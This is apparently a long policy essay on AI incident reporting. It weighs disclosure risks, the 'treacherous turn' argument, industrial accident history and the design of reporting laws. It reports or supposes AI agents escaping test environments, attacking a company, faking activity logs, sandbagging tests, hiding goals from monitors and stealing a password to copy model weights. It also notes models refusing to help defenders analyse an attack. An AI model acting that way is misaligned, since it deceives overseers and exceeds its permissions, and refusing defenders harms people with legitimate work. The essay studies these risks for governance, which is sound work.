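In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss before asking for an agreement on common limits (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The limits he proposed would be based partly on this measure, and developers would not cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

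Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, promptly used the 13 models in the record to calculate that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as evidence, at last, from a closed laboratory that pretraining still improves models. A competitor that had moved its money into later stages of training now has a reason to move some back. OpenAI's disclosure is an idea hazard because it revealed that a large improvement was possible but not how to make it.

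The figures are much less useful for working out who is ahead. In terms of the race models, OpenAI revealed its own speed but not the gap between it and its rivals. The loss is an average over tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so a naive comparison would make them look better than they are. The measure also ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, reported that among openly available reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rises about half as fast as it does among the best such models.

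One rival, Anthropic, responded to OpenAI's post with its own disclosure twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve, saying he was "responding in kind" and was eager to work on shared measures. He also listed three drawbacks of using loss to set a limit. Between the two posts, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures. He also quoted Nathan Calvin's guess that METR's unredacted report already contained Anthropic's. If Calvin is right, Anthropic considered its figures too sensitive to publish in early November but published them a month later, after OpenAI had published its own. Calvin has no inside information, though, and the redacted evidence may have been quite different.

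This is mildly encouraging, but it can't show that nobody sped up. A large training run takes months to plan and carry out, and a company that started one because of OpenAI's figures would have no reason to announce it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for pacing before they published. A mandate would cover developers that had not made that call, and they might use a competitor's figures differently.

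### What a mandate adds to products, leaks and staff moves

Competitors learn about each other all the time. They can buy access to each other's released models and test them, and they hire each other's staff. In 2024, for example, Jan Leike and John Schulman, two senior OpenAI researchers, moved to Anthropic. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises a related concern about OpenAI's proposed limits. If developers keep discovering better training methods but can't use them, those methods can leak or be stolen, and speed up someone else.

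A mandate's effect is limited to what rivals wouldn't have learned without it. In the first setting of the 2013 model, moving from private to public knowledge raised the danger by about 8 percentage points. If both teams would have discovered the gap anyway 70 percent of the time, a mandate would add only about 2.5 points.

The same discount applies to the invented payoffs for a published capability score: +1 in a calm future, +5 in one with warnings and −20 in a race. For the score to have a positive expected value on every credible forecast, the loss in the race future would have to be smaller than about 3.7. That would be true if rivals learned at least 82 percent of the harmful information from other sources. For a model already on sale, that seems plausible. For an unreleased model, it probably isn't. (The benefits would also shrink if the public learned the same things from products,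 though rivals look much harder than the public does.)

SB 53's disclosure rules are relatively safe because developers publish their reports when they release a model, and their summaries about internal use are confidential. Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal that developers announce a major capability when they first observe it is riskier, because rivals would learn of a lead that no product had yet revealed. Leaving out the company's name, as they suggested, would help only if readers couldn't guess it.

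The effect of a disclosure also depends heavily on whether it concerns capability or safety. In both race models, the dangerous information is about capability. If two equally capable teams, with enmity at 1, could not verify each other's safety, each would drop its own to zero, and disaster would be certain. If each could promise complete safety on condition that the other did the same, and check that the promise was kept, each would have an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5 to it instead of nothing. Mandated safety information would then be most valuable in a close race, where published capability scores do the most harm.

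*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. The oversight measure is mainly about safety and gives a competitor little help in building a stronger model. The other two could reveal more about where Anthropic thinks progress will come from.

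### Telling governments instead of rivals

Confidential reporting avoids most of this harm if the government can keep the reports secret. Kolt and Brass propose giving different recipients different information. Only governments would receive details of training methods and upcoming training runs. Governments, independent experts and other participating developers would receive reports of risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers that contributed no information would not receive any.

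The division is hard to apply. Kolt, Brass and their colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a capability. They also propose sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or long-term planning, with competitors. This evidence helps competitors test their own models for the same dangers, but it also gives them an idea of how advanced the reporting company is.

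A government office that holds every developer's files would also attract spies. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance a year of losing its secrets to a spy, and the office has the same chance, independently. If developers reported everything, each one's yearly risk would nearly double, to about 9.8 percent, and a single theft from the office would expose all of them at once. California's summaries are a less attractive target because they cover risk assessments, not training methods.

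Governments may also want to race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House's terms for AI companies in late September: press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for cooperation. A government that wants to race might treat a confidential report of a dangerous new capability as a reason to put that capability to military use before China does.

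The effect of disclosure also depends on the gap between countries. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If such a government learned from a report that its companies had caught up, it could therefore lose its reason to wait. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. The Air Force's missile estimate was confidential, so outsiders had little means of checking it.

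California's Office of Emergency Services is a better recipient of incident reports in one respect, because a state disaster agency has no weapons program or foreign rivals. But SB 53 allows it to pass those reports to the federal government, which has both.

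## What incident reports are worth if catastrophes come without warning

Confidential reporting does less harm than publishing reports, but it is useful only if there are incidents to report. Some of the people most worried about AI think the worst failure could come from a model with no recorded incidents. If they are right, a reporting law would collect information about other problems, and officials might take the lack of serious reports as a sign of safety.

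### Clean records and sudden failures

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical period in which driverless trucks and military drones occasionally kill people by mistake. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable AI in isolation and release it because its behavior improves as it becomes more capable. But the AI had cooperated only while it was weak, and once it is strong enough, it pursues its own aims. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

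The AI need not have planned this from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy gives helpful answers because it has no better method. It becomes dangerous when it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigate draw the wrong lesson and trust its successor. In that case, even a careful incident report would mislead its readers.

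An AI that conceals its aims would have few near misses because it chooses when to act. If it waited until it had a 95 percent chance of success, and estimated that chance correctly, it would fail, and so give a warning, only one time in 20.

Sudden jumps in ability could also remove the warnings, even if the AI hides nothing. Suppose models begin attempting a type of attack at an ability score of 80 but succeed only at 100 or above. If each new model scores 5 points more than the last, four models in a row will try and fail. If each gains 40 points, there is only an even chance that any model will score between 80 and 100.

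People may also see a warning and not recognize it. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes this argument about the arrival of human-level AI, but it also applies to accidents. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told his brother it was fifty years away. Histories make the signs of an invention look obvious because the historian already knows which ones mattered.

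Yudkowsky also describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three, five didn't report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10 percent of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects the signs of advanced AI to resemble smoke, which is "always going to be arguable".

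On this view, incident reports would give officials more warning signs to argue about. A legislature could make the reports more likely to prompt action by deciding in advance which ones require which response. None of the three state laws does this.

### Heinrich's triangle and its critics

People who design reporting systems usually expect many small accidents before a large one. This idea goes back to H.W. Heinrich's 1931 book on industrial accidents, which became one of the most influential in workplace safety. Heinrich estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

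Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate two claims about the triangle. The first is that less severe events outnumber more severe ones. The second, on which incident reporting mainly depends, is that both have similar causes. A factory might have 300 slips on wet floors for every explosion, but mopping the floors wouldn't prevent the explosion.

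*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) calls it a myth that reducing accident frequency reduces severe injuries equally. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because the original records are missing. Even a later edition had to rely on his earlier books.

National figures support the critics. According to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, recorded injuries and illnesses in American workplaces fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, without a similar fall in deaths and life-altering injuries. University of Waikato's *Dismantling the health and safety pyramid* cites insurance figures, collected by Manuele, in which accident claims under $2,000 fell by 37 percent between 1997 and 2003, while those above $50,000 fell by only 7 percent. Underreporting may explain some of this gap, since workers can hide minor injuries more easily than serious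 ones.

In *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, Krause (2010) used company records to show that about 80 percent of less serious injuries had little potential to be serious, and that serious injuries often had different causes. But Krause also found that serious injuries and deaths had their own identifiable precursors.

Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines have to report certain dangerous events, such as explosions, roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, even if nobody gets hurt. The researchers checked whether each kind of event predicted a death at the same mine the following year. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death.

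| Event in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | No clear effect |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | No clear effect |
| Dangerous event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent pattern came from mine size, because larger mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths. After the researchers allowed for size, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but dangerous events without injury still did. Each such event was associated with only a 2 percent increase in the odds of a death, though 35 of them would double the odds. Mines that went on to have a death had reported these events at nearly seven times the rate of other mines, but had reported injuries needing only treatment at less than twice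 the rate. The statistical model didn't allow for the type of mine. Underground mines may therefore account for part of this, because they have roofs that can fall, unlike gravel pits.

*Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which also used federal mine data, likewise found that less severe incidents can predict later deaths, with significant caveats.

The industrial evidence is therefore a good reason not to rely on counts of every minor mishap, but a much weaker reason to ignore near misses that involve the same hazard as a disaster. It also can't settle Bostrom's argument that an AI might conceal its aims, because industrial hazards such as cracked mine roofs don't have aims.

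### Good injury figures at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud that exploded. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

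BP's safety figures had looked excellent. In an investigation published in 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had reported its "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive in July 2004. Three workers died there that year. BP's refining executives considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that its safety performance so far in 2005 might be the best ever.

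BP had greatly reduced personal injuries, as a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker acknowledged in findings quoted by CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. But injury figures mostly measured hazards like falls, and BP used them to judge the risk of explosions. The Department of Energy (2007), summarizing the panel's findings, said this created a "false sense of confidence". The federal workplace safety agency made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

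Better indicators were available. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The same vent system had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Three of these were missing from all of BP's databases, and only two led to a safety investigation. The liquid in the tower had risen above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of startups during the previous five years. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

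The Texas City refinery explosion had plenty of precursors, which BP failed to report or act on while it rewarded managers for a different measure. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* says that refineries and chemical plants have since developed better safety indicators.

An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by treating a fall in wrong or offensive answers as evidence that its models won't evade their controls. Developers have commercial reasons to fix everyday errors, so those errors would probably become rarer whether or not the risk of evasion was shrinking. People in Bostrom's story make the same inference when they see fewer truck accidents and conclude that smarter AI is safer.

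### The arithmetic of silence

A quiet record should reassure people only as much as a disaster would have been likely to disturb it. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and a share s of disasters show reportable precursors. If harmless futures never produce such reports, the chance of disaster after a quiet period is

0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9].

| Share of disasters with precursors | Risk after a quiet record |
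|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 9.5% |

Someone who assumes the first row when the last is true will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four. The error grows if they treat each quiet year as fresh evidence. After three years they would put the risk at about 0.09 percent. If the years are quiet because the AI is hiding, the second and third add almost no evidence, so the true risk is still close to 9.5 percent.

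That could do harm. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and prevents a disaster that would cost 100. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, the precaution is worth taking, so a legislature with no reporting system takes it and loses 5. A legislature that has a reporting system and believes the first row drops the precaution after a quiet record. Its average loss falls to 2.4 if it is right, but rises to 9.5 if the last row is true, in which case it would have been better off without the reports.

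The legislature could avoid this by admitting that it doesn't know which row applies. If it gives the first and last rows even odds, a quiet record lowers its estimate only to about 6 percent, and it keeps the precaution. The harm comes from overconfidence about what a quiet record means. But a reporting law makes that mistake more tempting, because without one everybody knows that reports aren't being collected.

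A lack of reported incidents is even weaker evidence of safety when the reporting system misses many of them. American hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14 percent of harm in 2008. If 80 percent of AI disasters had a precursor and the state heard about 14 percent of those precursors, a lack of reports would lower the estimated risk of disaster from 10 percent to just 9 percent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Officials should therefore find little reassurance in a lack of reports today, whoever is right about treacherous turns.

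Someone who expects a treacherous turn might go further and call a clean record a bad sign, but then an incident would have to be a good sign. Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that harmless systems have a reportable incident 30 percent of the time, because they make clumsy mistakes, and dangerous ones only 5 percent of the time, because they are careful. A clean record then raises the chance that the system is dangerous to 13 percent. An incident would lower it to under 2 percent, yet few people would feel safer after learning that a model had attacked another company.

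### What the 2026 incidents foreshadow

The July break-in at Hugging Face looked to many people like the kind of precursor that reporting laws are meant to catch. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, told Kahn and Forlini that it should be a wake-up call about losing control of AI. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot" about models that choose actions their users don't want.

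The cybersecurity researcher Jake Williams suspected a more ordinary cause, a failure of controls in OpenAI's testing lab. If he is right, the incident foreshadows more security breaches at AI companies, and the remedy is better containment. Sridhar Iyer of the security company Versa similarly argued that controls have to stay outside the model and work regardless of its instructions.

Both readings can be true. Weak containment in the test environment explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. The disagreement matters more for predicting future incidents. If Williams is right, stronger containment should make them rare even as models improve, whereas Hobbhahn's reading implies that more capable models will keep finding ways around it.

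The break-in is evidence against the strongest form of the no-warning argument. Some agents concealed their actions by faking parts of their activity logs, but they attacked a company that could detect and stop them, whereas a patient AI would have waited. The break-in also had milder precursors, including the RubyGems attack in May.

Competition between developers makes early failures more likely too. If ten models from different developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of acting too soon and getting caught, the chance of at least one such warning is about 65 percent. Models trained in similar ways may behave similarly, which would lower that figure.

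Today's clumsy models may be a poor guide to later ones, and the response to incidents could make things worse. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous, and eight of those ten are clumsy enough to get caught. If developers withdraw the eight, two of the remaining 92 are dangerous, about 2 percent. But if they retrain the eight, and the retraining only teaches them not to get caught, ten of the 100 are still dangerous. The reports stop in both cases, so nobody could tell from the incident record whether the danger had fallen.

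### What reporting is worth without a warning

AI could also do serious harm through a series of worsening failures, with no hidden plan. Criminals might get better at using models, or companies might give agents more access than they can supervise. In those cases, incident reports can work much as they do in aviation. A reporting duty can be worth having even if it helps only in some futures.

However, false reassurance counts against a duty to report incidents confidentially. With the invented payoffs, that duty had an expected value of 1.1 on the forecast least favorable to it. Suppose that forecast also includes a 10 percent chance of a disaster without precursors. If false reassurance would make that future worse by more than 11, the duty has a negative expected value. A loss of 11 is about half the gain of 20 from reports in the future with warnings, and it is plausible if officials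 drop an important safeguard.

Reporting also builds the ability to respond to emergencies, even ones very different from those already reported. During the July attack, Hugging Face found that American companies' models refused to help analyze it, because requests to study an attack resemble requests to prepare one. It used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, instead. Developers and officials can fix that problem before a worse attack, for instance by arranging access for defenders. An agency that regularly handles reports will also know whom to call at each company. These preparations won't help much if an AI has already taken control by the time anyone notices.

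Developers can run tests and risk assessments before any incident occurs, and SB 53 already requires large developers to summarize them. They can show what a model is able to do even if it has never misbehaved. This matters because a model that can't get past its monitors is much less dangerous, whatever its aims. When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, they learned something about what a model with hidden aims could do, without having to find one.

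Tests can miss problems too. Bostrom's AI passes its tests, and a capable model might deliberately perform badly when researchers measure a dangerous ability. Sidhu and colleagues point out that models in use can fail in ways that nobody anticipated in testing. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Incident reports and tests therefore each catch some problems that the other misses, but both could miss a model that hides its aims well.

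### Evidence that would favor each side

People who disagree about precursors could say now what they expect to see:

| Evidence | If warnings usually come first | If the worst failures come without them |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier logs, searched after a serious incident | Milder events with the same cause | No trace, even in records the model couldn't alter |
| Models that researchers have trained to hide a goal | Monitors catch most of them before they succeed | Most succeed at the first attempt |
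| Behavior when a model thinks nobody is watching | Much the same as in tests | Clearly worse than in tests |
| Dangerous abilities in successive models | Steady improvement, with failed attempts along the way | Jumps from no attempts to reliable success |

The July break-in fits the middle column of the first row, but it is only one case. Even ten such cases wouldn't prove that an AI that conceals its behavior would give a warning, because all ten would come from models that got caught.

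The second row is more useful because researchers can design the test themselves. Suppose they train 100 models to hide a goal, and monitors catch 80 of the models before they succeed. That would be some evidence for the optimistic figure of 80 percent, though a model that researchers trained to hide a goal may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so on its own. If monitors caught only five, officials would have good reason to stop treating a quiet year as reassuring.

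## How design choices trade one risk against another

Fixing one problem with a reporting law often makes another worse. For instance, confidentiality keeps a dangerous finding from rivals, but it also hides a company's failures from the public.

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare). They describe any reporting system by seven features, which can be used to compare design choices. The last column of the table below applies these features to SB 53's duty to report incidents.

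| Feature | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Mostly learning, with penalties for silence |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims; regulators or others | Developers and the public, to a disaster agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
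| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing within government, yearly summary |

Wei and Heim's scheme helps to compare designs for AI incident reporting. It can't show that any of them is better than having no incident reporting, because Wei and Heim didn't weigh the costs and benefits of reporting as a whole.

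### Public or confidential

Confidential reporting eases the worries about races, dangerous knowledge and, to some extent, lawsuits, but outsiders can't tell whether companies report honestly or whether officials act on the reports. Wei and Heim point to product manufacturers that used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep defects out of public view.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, suggests "reports confidential, lessons public" as a compromise. The company could correct errors and point out concrete dangers in publishing a lesson, but it wouldn't have the final say. Any exception to publication would be narrow, documented and temporary.

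This works best for faults that companies can fix quickly. They can often patch a security hole, but Wei and Heim note that unsafe behavior may be harder to remove from a model. If a fix takes a year, the agency has to choose between leaving other developers unaware of the problem and publishing a weakness that people can still exploit. Because there are so few frontier developers, a lesson detailed enough to be useful may also reveal who reported it.

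### Immunity or penalty

In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the other side in a lawsuit couldn't obtain the reports. Survey respondents may overstate their willingness to report, and protecting reports doesn't always lead to wide participation. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's confidential reporting system, with NASA again running it, only 23 of 800 railroads took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

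Some evidence also suggests that accountability helps. Kesari (2023), which Wei and Heim cite, found that making companies report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to admit a breach. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone learning from the reports, and full immunity might well remove it.

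Companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records, leaving investigators with little to examine. The founder of the AI Incident Database thinks efforts to collect AI safety data are probably at an impasse, and that the way to end it is for companies to integrate their legal and engineering departments better.

### Broad or narrow triggers

One hospital study found that 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law that required reports only of major harm would miss over 99 percent of them, including most precursors to major harm.

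A broader reporting trigger can bring in more reports but produce fewer lessons. Suppose an agency can investigate 12 reports a year. Under a narrow trigger it receives 20, of which five would teach other developers something, so investigating 12 at random yields three lessons on average. Under a broad trigger it receives 200, of which 20 are useful, so investigating 12 at random yields only 1.2. To get three lessons again, staff would have to choose reports well enough that a quarter of those they investigate are useful, when only a tenth of all reports are.

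Narrow definitions have a different weakness because companies can exploit them. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and Kesari found that companies then failed to report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed the loophole. When rules about which documents to hand over were unclear, car manufacturers told regulators that certain faults weren't related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for those same faults.

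Combining broad triggers with penalties gives a company more reason not to look for incidents. Wei and Heim found a consensus in the research that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. A state that widens its triggers therefore has to become more lenient, which people who want binding rules oppose.

### Regulator or independent recipient

A regulator can make a company fix a fault, so companies are more careful about what they tell it. The regulator may not want the reports either, because a long list of failures in an industry it supervises makes it look bad. An independent body faces less of that pressure and wins trust more easily, but it can only recommend a fix. The railroads' experience suggests that independence alone doesn't bring in reports.

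Aviation's approach to incident reporting is harder to copy in the AI industry for two reasons. Some of aviation's voluntary programs rely on labor unions, which AI companies almost entirely lack. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a similar relationship between an agency and a few rich AI developers could lead to regulatory capture.

| Option | What it eases | What it worsens |
|---|---|---|
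| Public reports | Empty disclosure, official inaction | Races, dangerous knowledge, fear of lawsuits |
| Confidential reports | Races, dangerous knowledge, fear of lawsuits | Empty disclosure, official inaction |
| Immunity | Fear of lawsuits | Weak incentives to prevent incidents |
| Penalties | Weak incentives to prevent incidents | Fear of lawsuits, thin records |
| Broad triggers | Missed near misses | Compliance costs, overload, habituation |
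| Narrow triggers | Compliance costs, overload | Missed near misses, false reassurance |
| Regulator | Reporting as a substitute for binding rules | Fear of lawsuits, fear of licensing |
| Independent recipient | Fear of punishment | Nobody has to act on a report |

### Four ways to combine the choices

SB 53 requires developers to report to an agency that doesn't regulate AI, whereas in Europe they report to a regulator. Developers that sign Europe's Code of Practice must also provide much more information. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must update the authorities every four weeks until they resolve an incident, then file a final report within 60 days. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research and public databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

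CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, proposed a hybrid reporting system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals could volunteer others, and the public, including journalists, could report through a separate channel. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend changes. CSET argues that each kind of reporting is inadequate alone, and that leaving reporting to individual states produces data nobody can combine. Cybersecurity reporting in the US is already fragmented. According to Wei and Heim, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

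The advantage of combining mandatory and voluntary reporting is that each channel can have its own rules. A state could punish a company for hiding a serious incident and still protect an engineer who volunteers a near miss. But companies would then want to send serious incidents through the more lenient voluntary channel, so legislators would have to specify that a voluntary report doesn't satisfy the duty to report.

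In 2026 the Linux Foundation published a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would share information about AI failures, mainly security incidents. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, drafted it within a week of forming. Accascina thinks aviation's reporting system is a sound comparison, but that SAFE lacks that system's most important part, a neutral public body like NASA at the center. Governments could join SAFE only as "non-controlling observers". Its members would in effect decide what counts as an incident and who learns from it, and developers outside the network could keep making mistakes that members already understood.

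Accascina doesn't want industry to wait for governments, but he would bring public institutions into SAFE before its pilot phase sets the categories. His example is the internet's system of names and addresses. The United States chose private-sector management for it in 1998, which brought speed and technical skill, but the arrangement didn't gain international legitimacy until 2016.

A reader, Justin Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without anyone's report, while an AI body that depends on volunteers has no such leverage. Accascina conceded this but said SAFE would at least provide a common record. That assessment seems fair. SAFE could warn other developers quickly, which neither government system is designed to do, but it couldn't hold a member to account.

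| | SB 53 | EU AI Office | CSET hybrid | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers must, the public may | Developers must | Companies must in some cases, anyone may in others | Members who choose to |
| Who receives it | State disaster agency | Regulator | Independent outside body | Industry network |
| Who looks for causes | Nobody has to | The developer, for the regulator | Independent agency | The network |
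| What outsiders get | Yearly summary | Little by default | Safety recommendations | Lessons the network releases |

### What turns a report into a lesson

Whoever receives a report needs skilled staff, access to records, logs that still exist, and a way to warn other developers.

SB 53 sets no minimum staff for the Office of Emergency Services' AI work, and little is publicly known about how many people do it. At least one specialist, Michael Chen, has joined the Office since working on the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law scattered regulatory functions instead of creating a dedicated regulator with binding authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on news stories, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's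 suspicions.

Investigations can be expensive. OpenAI gave METR's investigators $400,000 in computing credits. At that rate, ten inquiries a year would cost the state about $4 million in computing alone, unless it also accepted credits from the companies it was investigating. METR's investigators also used a model from the same family as the attackers, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

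The Office also has no power under SB 53 to compel developers to hand over records. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, though he accuses OpenAI of resisting them. Europe's AI Office has stronger powers, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. But it may start with too little information, since the detailed reports come from a voluntary code.

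Investigative powers don't help if the evidence is gone. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical records, such as an agent's actions and changes to its permissions, from organizational ones, such as who approved a design and which safeguards were meant to be in place. With only the technical records, an investigator might learn how an agent reached the internet but not why anyone had allowed it to. They also warn that the memory systems of current AI agents may not let investigators trace an agent's actions in this way. Flores describes a case at Alibaba in which a firewall detected an agent called ROME escaping during training. The team assumed it was an ordinary security breach until they matched the firewall's timestamps with the training records.

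California's SB 53 sets up no channel for warning other developers, which may be its biggest gap. If an agent escaped through a flaw in widely used testing software, another company might therefore keep using that software.

### California's certified verifiers

Outside experts could make up for some of the missing staff. SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. According to the text of the act in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider a verifier's technical expertise, its handling of conflicts of interest and its freedom from control by the company it assesses. The company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

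That rule doesn't stop a company from hiring a more lenient verifier the next year. The state also might not learn what verifiers find. Each verifier must file a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding, but the act doesn't require the report to include conclusions about any developer.

No company has to hire a verifier, and lawmakers removed the main reward for doing so. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the bill changed. An early draft gave developers of certified models a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A later draft only presumed that these developers had taken reasonable care, and a victim could try to disprove that. Under the final act, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle a case. The early draft's defense would have brought verifiers more customers but also made a lenient certificate more valuable.

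The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed amendments in August that dropped a planned standards commission, but called the system premature. OpenAI supported SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from certain audits after that. California's governor has since ordered the agency to finish the verifiers' criteria by May 1, 2027, eight months before the legal deadline, and to speed up the registry.

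If the legislature adopted California's November recommendations, verifiers would have guaranteed customers. But under the proposed shutdown power, developers would know that they could lose a product by reporting candidly. Governor-elect Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

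### One near miss under two designs

Suppose an AI agent working inside a company finds an employee's password and uses it to try to copy an unreleased model to an outside server, but a network filter blocks the transfer. SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report, but both designs below would cover the event.

| Feature | Built for learning | Built for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent a repeat anywhere | Make the developer answer for it |
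| Reporter and recipient | Any employee or company, to an independent safety body | The company, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Safety, security and rights |
| Trigger | Any hazard or near miss | Harm, plus listed near misses such as attempts to copy a model |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, with legal protection | Mandatory, with penalties |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Company named in the findings |
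| What follows | Investigation and alerts | Audit, orders and fines |

Under the learning design, an engineer sees the filter's alert and files a report that week. The company hands over its logs because neither regulators nor plaintiffs can use what it gives the safety body. Analysts find that a popular testing tool had saved the password in a file the agent could read. They warn every developer that uses the tool, without naming the company, and the other developers fix the problem within days. But the safety body can't make the first company change anything, so the company's managers can postpone better controls if they think these would delay a release.

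Under the accountability design, the company has 72 hours to report. Its lawyers write a short, accurate account that leaves out the cause. The regulator demands the logs, finds the same saved password, and orders the company to keep its agents away from model weights until it has better controls. That order protects the public from this company more reliably than advice would. Other developers learn about the testing tool when the regulator publishes its findings, perhaps months later.

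The designs differ even more if this was the third such attempt in a year. The safety body may know about all three but be unable to punish the company for ignoring its advice. The regulator could punish the company, but may have heard only about the third attempt if the company's lawyers had decided that the first two didn't count as attempts.

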